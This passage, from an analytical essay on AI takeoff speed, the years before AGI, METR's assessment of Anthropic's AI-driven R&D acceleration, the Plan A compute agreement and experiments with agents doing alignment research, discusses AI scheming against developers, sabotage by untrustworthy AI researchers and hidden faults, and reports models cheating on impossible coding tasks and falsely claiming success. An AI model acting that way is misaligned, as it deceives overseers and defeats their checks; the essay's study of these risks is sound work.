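If half of a strand is waiting, making the researchers five times faster than Greenblatt assumed saves only about two months. With researchers at 50 times human speed, a strand can include only about six months of waiting in a one-year window, or about two and a half years in a three-year window. So someone who expects late AI labour to solve the serial problems has to believe that those problems consist almost entirely of thinking.

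### What AI researchers might have to wait for

Greenblatt accepts that his AI researchers would have fairly little computing power for each year of labour. He thinks they could still spend a very long time on purely theoretical questions, which Soares considers the most serial. If he is right, AI labour would help most with the questions where Soares expects human labour to help least. Experiments would be harder to speed up. Testing whether an alignment method still works in a larger model may require training that model, and researchers who think faster would not shorten the training run.

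MIRI discusses the same limit when it describes what a superintelligence could do. It imagines a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as humans, and accepts that they wouldn't develop technology 10,000 times as fast. A car that went 100 times faster wouldn't make grocery shopping 100 times faster, because the driver would still have to sit in traffic and walk around the shop. But MIRI expects fast thinkers to find ways to need fewer tests. Designers of space probes already do this by planning carefully and running cheap simulations, because every real test is slow and expensive.

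If fast thinkers can replace most weapons tests with planning, AI systems that work on alignment can probably replace some of their experiments too. Alignment may be harder to simulate, though, because researchers would want to know how a new kind of mind behaves when it has real power, and a simplified simulation might leave that behaviour out.

The new generations of researchers that Soares says are needed might also arrive sooner with AI. People need decades to grow up, learn a field and replace its ideas, but a company could train a new model in months. If each of his three rounds took four months, all three would take a year. This estimate assumes each new model would bring a fresh view. Twelve thousand copies of one model may all miss the same thing, and a successor trained on their papers might inherit their mistaken ideas.

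People might be the slowest part. A company could let the research run and interrupt it only after finding a problem, but someone would still have to decide when to trust the results, and governments might have to agree on what to do with them.

The time available may shrink as the researchers get faster. Greenblatt has guessed elsewhere that when AI fully automates AI research, AI progress will be 10 to 50 times as fast as today, with 20 as his middle estimate. At 20 times today's rate, six months would bring ten years of present-day progress. If superintelligence were five years of present-day progress away at the handover, it would arrive in three months, before even the purely theoretical strands were finished.

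Alignment research therefore has to speed up enough relative to capability research to finish in time. In this example, AI labour makes alignment research 50 times faster and capability research only 20 times faster, but alignment researchers still finish too late because they have 25 years of work left and capability researchers have five. If the company halved the pace of capability research, superintelligence would take six months and alignment would be finished at about the same time. A slower takeoff gives alignment researchers more time, which helps most with the work that AI can't speed up.

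### The AI researchers have to be trustworthy already

Greenblatt's estimate applies to systems that match or exceed the best human experts in most digital research, which would already be AGI or very close to it. So most of the labour he describes would arrive between AGI and superintelligence, after the final phase. Before AGI, weaker systems would speed up research by less. If they tripled the speed of serial research, a 25-year strand would still take more than eight years. Greenblatt's figures therefore support Cotra's hopes for crunch time better than they support the strict claim about the years before AGI.

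He also assumes that these systems are almost perfectly aligned with what their developers want, even on open-ended problems that people can't easily check. If so, he thinks a company could put 20% of its resources into alignment and 80% into capability and would probably be fine. He argues that anyone who still expects disaster must think that takeoff is very fast or that alignment is very difficult. He allows that alignment research might instead depend so heavily on computing power that extra labour adds little.

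A contributor to MIRI's essay replied that Greenblatt had assumed most of the answer. Methods that work on today's models may not work on AI that can do research on its own, and that AI would have to be aligned before anyone could trust its alignment research. This argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. On this view, people have already lost many of the technical ways to change course, and more capable AI helps them with safety no more than with capability.

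Greenblatt agreed that the alignment he was assuming might never happen. He thought there was about a 40% chance that such systems would scheme by default, meaning they would secretly work against their developers. But he expected practical research to reduce that risk, and noted that if systems weren't scheming, people could test them many times before handing over the work. He would be sceptical of anyone who put the risk of this whole approach below 3%, at least without the option of a long pause.

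Greenblatt is right that takeoff speed matters a great deal once AIs can be trusted to do research, since they could do decades' worth of human work in a few extra months. If they can't be trusted, they may instead produce decades' worth of sabotage, or of confident but wrong work, in the same time. A slow takeoff then helps mainly by giving people longer to discover that the AIs can't be trusted.

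### Where another researcher matters most today

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice to aim technical research at a fast takeoff can hold even if a fast takeoff is unlikely. If a slow takeoff would bring a hundred times as much safety work as a fast one, and returns to that work are logarithmic, an extra year of research today is worth about a hundred times as much if takeoff is fast. A researcher choosing between the two scenarios should then aim at a fast takeoff even if its probability is only about 1%.

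This calculation assumes that one more researcher can still make a difference in a fast takeoff. If the problem needs 25 more years of serial work and takeoff begins in five, extra work aimed at a complete solution may achieve nothing. It might be better to work on something that needs less serial work, such as a way to detect the problem and stop.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord give different advice on strategy, which is to push for a slow takeoff, because strategic choices can change the speed. Their example is neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain. They expect it to be harder to understand and control than AI with a clearer internal design, so it would be a bad kind to have in a fast takeoff. But because it is harder to understand, it may also be worse at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely.

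A made-up example shows how this could reverse the choice. Suppose clearly designed AI has a 50% chance of a fast takeoff, and goes well 10% of the time if takeoff is fast and 60% if it is slow. Its overall chance of going well is 35%. Suppose neuromorphic AI has only a 20% chance of a fast takeoff, and goes well 5% of the time if takeoff is fast and 50% if it is slow. Its overall chance is 41%. Someone who considered only fast takeoffs would choose clearly designed AI, but neuromorphic AI is the better choice even though it does worse at either speed, because it makes a fast takeoff, the more dangerous kind, less likely.

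For the same reason, Cotton-Barratt and Ord worried about drawing too much attention to AI that improves itself. Safety researchers have good reason to study it, because it could cause a fast takeoff. But if they persuade developers that it is powerful, more developers may try to build it.

If AI can do alignment work, the amount of late work depends less on a slow takeoff. On Greenblatt's numbers, AI would do 300,000 person-years of alignment work in six months, as much as a thousand people would do in 300 years. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call a six-month takeoff fast. There may therefore be least late work if AI labour never becomes useful for alignment, because the systems are untrustworthy, have the wrong skills or exist for too short a time. Research that makes a safe handover to AI more likely would help in all but the shortest takeoffs.

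The same figures give a reason to start early on tasks that AI couldn't speed up. Doing a year of pure thinking now shortens the late work by only about a week if AI could later do that thinking at 50 times human speed. But if the rest of the work is waiting for a year-long experiment that nobody can hurry, finishing it now saves a whole year. The same is true of a year spent getting governments to agree on something. Early theory is still a good hedge in case trustworthy AI researchers never arrive.

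### Which timelines give the most leverage

Forethought asks a similar question about timelines instead of takeoff. It compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each, it estimates how much good people could do, which it calls leverage, separately from how likely the date is. The scenarios also differ in takeoff speed, because Forethought expects takeoff to be slower if it starts later. For example, if AI is hard to improve, AGI will take longer to arrive and progress after it will also be slower.

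People often argue that short timelines deserve the most attention because the risk is higher and fewer people will have worked on it. Those reasons have some force, but longer timelines give people more time to build up money, staff and understanding. A community growing 10 to 25% a year would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. It might also have longer to use AI systems as researchers, which could be much easier to employ in large numbers than people. But governments and other funders would also have had more time to deal with the problem themselves, so one community's work might make less difference.

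Forethought adds that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Two of its contributors separately estimated the chance of a near-best future without a takeover. Each multiplied the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding serious mistakes in how those people develop and combine their values.

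One contributor got 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. The other was much more pessimistic and got 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Both gave 2035 the highest value, roughly 30 to 50% above 2027 and 55 to 90% above 2045. They thought an early date made it more likely that a handful of people would seize power, and a late date made it more likely that China or other authoritarian states would control more of the future. The 90% figure looks slightly too high, because the first contributor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, which would reduce it to about 75%.

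On these estimates, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point if AI research is automated in 2035 should focus on automation in 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points in that case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that condition. Funders may not, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars quickly. Forethought therefore advises people working directly to prevent a takeover to focus on timelines closer to two years than ten, and funders to focus on timelines closer to ten. It tentatively suggests that people trying to improve the future in other ways focus on timelines of more than ten years, because society is then more likely to avoid a takeover and benefit from their work.

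Forethought's advice to people doing direct work resembles Cotton-Barratt and Ord's, since both steer today's researchers towards cases where less help will arrive later. But a 30 to 50% difference in the value of the future matters much less than a hundredfold difference in what an extra year of research achieves. The smaller difference would change a researcher's choice only if the work were almost equally useful in both cases. Forethought describes its note as rough and its numbers as guesses, and says that repeating the exercise on a different day could easily have put 2027 first.

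## How long the final phase looks likely to be

How long the final phase lasts depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research. At the leading companies, AI agents already write code, repair research software and run experiments. When that work leads to a better model, that model can do more of the work on the next one. Forecasts of a fast takeoff rest on this feedback loop. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, adds that people still set the research priorities, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

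### When the loop speeds up

The loop doesn't guarantee acceleration, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites work by Nicholas Bloom and other economists, who found that in many industries research effort has kept rising while each unit of effort has achieved less. Progress can still accelerate if the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. For example, if each improvement to an AI takes twice as much work as the one before but makes researchers three times as productive, the time between improvements shrinks by a third at every step. If each improvement makes them only one and a half times as productive, the time grows by a third.

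Tom Davidson built an early formal model of this process in 2023, in the Open Philanthropy report that measures takeoff from 20% automation to 100%. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reduce the question to three numbers. AI progress sustains its own acceleration if

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

Here *c* is how much a model improves when algorithms become more efficient, meaning that developers need less computing power to reach a given capability. The number *e* is how much total research effort rises when the model improves, and *r* is how much efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort. As ideas get harder to find, *r* falls.

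Davidson later worked on the same question with Daniel Eth at Forethought. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Davidson and Eth's 2025 estimates suggest that better algorithms alone don't lead to further discoveries fast enough to sustain acceleration. Sustaining it would also require something else, such as AI that does some of the research.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate *c* from the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which tripling efficiency has added about seven points. They set *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have companies' staff and experimental computing power. The condition then holds if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15%. At that threshold, the seven points gained from tripling efficiency triple research effort, so efficiency can keep tripling every year without more people or chips.

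So far the loop seems weaker than that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point. At that rate, tripling efficiency would not even double research effort. They conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though they expect each new point to raise productivity more than the last.

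That conclusion is fragile because it depends on *r*. Some researchers think algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would roughly double *r* and lower the threshold to about 7% per point. The 9% would then be enough. But companies may be adding research effort faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI, for example, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

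The loop can speed up research a great deal even below the threshold where it becomes self-sustaining. On the 9% figure, *r* × *e* × *c* is about 0.56. If people make algorithms 1% more efficient, the better AI adds another 0.56%, that gain adds another 0.32%, and the total approaches 2.3%. Research could therefore run more than twice as fast as it would through people's efforts alone, and still slow down once companies stopped adding people and chips. If the product rose to 0.9, the same 1% would eventually become 10%.

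### Why the loop might stall

AI may speed up only part of the work. Suppose AI can improve the process that accounts for half the computation used in training, but not the process that accounts for the rest. Even if AI eliminated the first half, the total would only fall by half. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making an existing model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network.

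Better algorithms may also need more chips. Some past improvements have helped large training runs much more than small ones, so a company that couldn't expand its training runs might get little from similar improvements. Rising income from AI could pay for more chips, which would create a second loop through the economy, but Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower.

Like Cotra, they think AI might improve quickly at AI research and slowly at most other work. This narrow acceleration could begin long before AGI and make the final phase longer than the pace of AI research suggests. But it might also produce a new learning method that soon improves AI at everything else.

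Experiments on self-improving systems don't yet settle how long the final phase will be. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys systems that rewrite their own programs, generate their own training data or automate experiments. Some keep useful changes, and in limited settings they get better at producing the next change. Wen finds no proof that improvement reliably accelerates in any of them.

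### What public measurements show

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. In January 2026 it estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. But foxphilip explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that long tasks are increasingly expensive to build and check, so METR is running out of tasks hard enough for the best models. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Its estimates are good evidence that progress sped up before 2026, but they can't show how quickly the strongest models have improved since.

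Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of the four measures it examined, including its index and METR's time horizons. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a single jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. This looks more like the effect of a new method than of a feedback loop, which should make progress keep accelerating, but a few years of data may be too little to tell the difference.

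OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI says humans remain central to the work.

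The company also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team's output is proportional to its staff, a team willing to give up 40% of its staff thinks its agents raise output by about two thirds. That is a large gain, but far smaller than the speedup researchers tend to report when asked directly.

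### Anthropic's doubled pace

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff for eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded in findings published on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It was much less confident in its estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

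If the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8. That is close to Anthropic's estimate in its public risk report in August, which described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and thought the public version understated the acceleration overall. The difference between 1.8 and 2 may matter for Anthropic's own safety rules, but METR's measurements are much too rough to distinguish between them.

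The estimated acceleration also depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. The benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers, so the models may have improved less at messier work.

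Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. This is some evidence for those conclusions, since he has seen the data, but he is hardly independent.

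Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR found. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the company's strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that people answer such questions inaccurately.

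But even if the staff were right, the company as a whole might only work twice as fast. Suppose researchers spend about 45% of a project waiting for training runs and other things that AI can't speed up. If they do the remaining 55% twelve times as fast, the project takes about half as long.

### Forecasts of when the phase will end

A faster pace shortens the final phase, but estimates of how much vary widely. Suppose AGI was six years away at the old pace. If the pace has doubled and stays there, AGI is three years away. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace puts it between two and just over four and a half years away. If the pace has doubled and keeps doubling every year, AGI is a little over a year and a half away.

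METR saw no sign of major obstacles to progress over the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, computing power or data. But it had little confidence in this, and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

Most published forecasts are about the automation of AI research, which might come well before AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project's forecasting, gave his forecast in a July 2026 interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Cunningham and colleagues quote the other forecasts in the table.

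| Forecaster | Date | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by METR | August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | 20% |
| Superforecasters surveyed by METR | August 2025 | The same | 8% |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic | May 2026 | AI can build its own successor by the end of 2028 | 60% |
| Kokotajlo | July 2026 | AI fully automates AI research | Median by the end of 2028 |

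Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Superforecasters are people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The 2025 group was asked about a much less dramatic development than Clark and Kokotajlo were, but still thought it unlikely.

Since then the evidence has moved towards the faster forecasts. Epoch's index rises by about the same amount each time effective compute triples, so gaining points twice as fast is roughly equivalent to growing effective compute twice as fast. If METR is right, Anthropic had gone a good part of the way towards a threefold acceleration with about three years left. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

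thezvi adds that a naive extrapolation puts full automation less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the acceleration will continue, and the evidence about what might stop it is mostly in the parts of METR's report that Anthropic removed. Clark and Kokotajlo may be more reliable guides, but neither is a neutral observer. Clark co-founded a company whose value depends on rapid progress, and Kokotajlo is well known for his short timelines. Kokotajlo's strongest argument is that AI has overcome every barrier people have named within a couple of years. The best remaining candidate, he thinks, is how much data models need in order to learn, and he expects this to matter less in AI research because companies can generate data for it.

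If the final phase began in 2026 and AGI comes soon after Kokotajlo's date, the phase will last two or three years. That is long enough for late work to matter a lot. But if AI automates its own research while remaining poor at other things, AGI could take much longer.

### Whether the phase has already begun

The final phase is defined as the last years before AGI, so nobody can be sure when it starts until AGI arrives. People therefore look for other markers, which put the start at different times.

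Anthropic's rules for handling dangerous models include an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models had plausibly crossed it by mid-July 2026. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe. After reading METR's larger report, Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

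Crunch time, as Cotra defines it, has probably not begun. It starts when AI has automated nearly all AI research at the leading company, and OpenAI's agents still fail more than half the time on tasks that take a person a few hours. McCandlish says METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Another company may have automated more without publishing such figures, but nothing public suggests that any company is close to that point.

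Takeoff starts later still if it is measured by economic growth. World output has not doubled in the past four years, so by Christiano's test takeoff hasn't begun. If AI fully automates its own research in 2028, takeoff may well count as fast by his test. People who expected AI to transform the world gradually before it became extremely powerful would then have been wrong about its effect on the world, though perhaps right that the technology would develop gradually.

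Company leaders increasingly talk as if recursive self-improvement (RSI) has begun. The post *2027* on the personal blog therandomarchivist reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that the company was starting to get onto the "RSI treadmill". It also reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected this to bring further acceleration over the next year. However, executives have good commercial reasons to say such things, and AI can contribute to its own development long before AGI is close.

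How researchers spend their time may be a better sign. OpenAI says that documented work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase in any of its major research areas. Growth picked up after the Hugging Face attack in July. People who expect most useful work to come in the final phase have predicted a late surge like this, though the rise so far is much smaller than the hundredfold increase they forecast.

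Together, these markers suggest that AI has begun to speed up its own development substantially but is not yet close to running it. The final phase can reasonably be said to have begun if today's models count as close to AGI, but not if it starts only when AI can do most alignment research on its own.

The public may also learn late that progress has accelerated. thezvi argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could explain the recent data as a single jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. Cotra's plan depends on people noticing crunch time as it approaches, which will be difficult if the best evidence stays inside the companies.

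### Making the phase longer

The length of the final phase is partly a choice. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, which showed that a company will stop when it sees a serious enough danger. The pause was far too short to change the forecasts.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that he made the call while METR was still examining his company. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

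Kokotajlo thinks a delay of a few months would probably not be enough. Like Yudkowsky, he worries that misaligned systems would hide their faults. He also expects the way developers build AI to change several times before superintelligence, and thinks companies may have to stop and redo some training runs each time. Four such changes would add two years if each added six months. Safe systems might also take longer to train.

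He doubts that even a decade would be enough if only humans did the research. He thinks a few years might be enough with a billion aligned AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as people. Like Greenblatt's, his estimate depends on getting trustworthy AI researchers first, but he wants much more time to get them.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for gaining that time. The United States and China would agree to prevent an uncontrolled acceleration of AI research. This would delay superintelligence by roughly a decade, from within a few years to around 2040.

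The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped write some of the plan, explains how it would work. Only a few companies design and make advanced AI chips, so the two governments could control where new ones go. They would trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, then move them into data centres that each side could inspect. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. The governments would raise the permitted level of AI capability together, then stop in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the best human experts.

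Those systems would already be AGI. Compared with Kokotajlo's forecast, the plan would therefore lengthen the final phase by perhaps six years, then add about five more between AGI and superintelligence. In that second period, huge numbers of AIs would work on alignment inside closely guarded data centres. At first, people would rely on guards and monitoring because they couldn't yet assume the AIs were aligned. If alignment still wasn't solved by 2040, the pause could continue.

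But the pause couldn't safely last forever. Arms agreements tend to collapse, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years by Astral Codex Ten's count. Better chips and algorithms would make dangerous systems cheaper to build, until somebody could train one on equipment small enough to hide. A long delay would also leave people exposed to other dangers that AI might help prevent, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

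According to the plan, inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The decade estimate may be optimistic. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then after about four years 1.5% of a country's chips could train a model that had once needed all of them. The agreement should slow that improvement, and a secret project would need chips for experiments as well as training. But the plan requires companies to publish their research, which a secret project could read.

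A broken agreement would also leave a compute overhang. Kokotajlo thinks the competitors might by then have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. He proposes destroying the data centres built after the agreement if it breaks down. This may be the hardest part of the plan to enforce, because each government would have to give up its most valuable machines just as its rival became a threat again.

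The paper gives something like Plan A only a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He supports the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

### Whether anyone can choose the pace

One objection is that competition and technology set the pace, whatever people prefer. Companies and countries fear losing their lead. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 supports this objection. Its chief executive publicly asked for a slowdown and other leading companies agreed with him, but METR still found no sign that progress was about to slow. The decision to hide what was causing the acceleration was also partly a response to competition.

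Plan A is meant to answer this objection, since neither country would have to slow down alone or take the other's word. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If he is right, the United States would lose less by acting first than the objection assumes. But acting first wouldn't help if Chinese companies could keep improving without new American work to copy, and an American government that feared this would be reluctant to try it.

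Technology limits people's choice over how long the final phase lasts, but doesn't remove it. An agreement can prevent large experiments much more easily than new ideas, so a pause becomes harder to maintain as the amount of hardware needed falls. For the next few years, though, training the strongest models will probably still take enormous data centres, which governments and even local residents can block. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If progress continues to depend on new computing power, such opposition could lengthen the final phase without any agreement between companies or countries, though it wouldn't ensure that anyone spent the extra time on alignment.

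## Can the work be done late, and do earlier results last?

Extra years before AGI would help only if people or AI systems could use them for alignment research and the results still held in the stronger systems that came next. Several experiments from 2026 and OpenAI's tests of its newest models are relevant to these conditions.

### Ten faults that researchers can score

The best evidence that AI can do alignment research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 retrained small language models to misbehave less.

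They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that other researchers had already learned to measure. Five are familiar from chatbots: agreeing with a user's mistake (sycophancy), making claims that a source doesn't support, sounding confident without knowing the answer, revealing private information, and treating people differently by demographic group. The others were obeying a harmful request in disguise (a jailbreak), obeying instructions hidden in a document, stating something the model knows to be false, taking power it doesn't need, and satisfying the measure of a goal instead of the goal itself (reward hacking).

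Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and spent about half an hour training a model with it. The agents could see one another's results and kept going for up to 48 hours. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and another AI checked their code for this before each run.

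The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed. If a model's honesty score rose from 40% to 85%, the method had closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75% of the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, multiplying the shares together and taking the nth root for n tests. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore scored zero, where an ordinary average would have given it 60%. They also excluded any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

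Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains mostly held up in conversations where an automated auditor called Petri tried to provoke bad behaviour. But when agents trained against only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

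### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the ten faults. Each researcher had at least a year's experience, had written a paper on one of the faults, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the human ideas. On three of the seven, though, the agents had little to beat, because no human idea both improved the score and passed the check for damage.

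Anthropic doesn't call this a direct comparison, because the people never saw their ideas tested and so couldn't improve them. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault and learned from the results. Picking the best of so many methods also makes that method look better than it is. If all 150 methods really closed 50% of the gap, and measurement error had a standard deviation of five points, the best would appear to close about 63% by luck alone. Luck can't explain the whole result, since the winning methods also worked on the unseen tests.

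On deception, the agents' advantage depends on which people they are compared with. The agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while the ideas of six human researchers closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean that one expert's untested idea closed around two thirds of the gap. The agents were much cheaper, costing about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips used for training, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

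The agents relied heavily on earlier human work. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique. In a single trial where Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research, the agents closed 21% of the sycophancy gap, down from 29%. But giving agents a human researcher's idea to start from made no clear difference across 30 runs. One trial without the survey is weak evidence, but it fits Shlegeris's expectation that people in the endgame will mostly apply techniques whose ingredients already exist. It also suggests that early research can multiply what AI labour achieves later.

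Other researchers had similar success earlier in the year. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. So AI can probably already do useful work on faults that people know how to measure.

### Research questions without a score

The same model did much worse on open research questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how controllable they are, which is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resemble what it was trained on. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on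 the model and additional money for chips. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would any conference submission.

The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. But the agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty software and running hundreds of experiments. Before the results came in, Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered on this point expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

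The agents failed mainly in their judgement. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. They stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they knew that their papers weren't good enough. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found most serious, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

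This last result might offer a way to train better researchers, if an AI that can tell good research from bad rewards another for avoiding the bad. Nobody knows whether the agents' own reviewer could do this, because it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of review and might have rejected anything.

Two papers are a very small sample. The human reviewers knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own ways of answering the questions. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same way, so the failures weren't limited to one model. Companies have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with some newer ones.

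OpenAI's own figures are more favourable but still show agents depending on people. In September 2026 the company announced an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But high-level planning was still a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure doesn't distinguish quick clarifications from major help, so the agents may have needed less help than it suggests. But if AIs doing research thought as fast as Greenblatt assumed, even quick clarifications would leave them waiting for people most of the time.

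### Why a clear score matters

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), offers an explanation for this difference. It distinguishes "crisp" tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those where human judgement is systematically wrong, because people will approve bad answers without noticing.

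They think alignment contains many such tasks. Because of the first critical try, researchers have to measure substitutes, such as honesty in a test, and then judge what the results mean for a system with real power. Capability researchers usually have an easier time because they can measure what they want directly.

Bowkis and colleagues' argument doesn't assume that the AIs doing the research are treacherous. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so those that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss. Wentworth makes the same complaint about commercial training. There are already signs of the problem. When developers set impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. The developers could catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible, but nobody has a list of which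 alignment problems have no solution.

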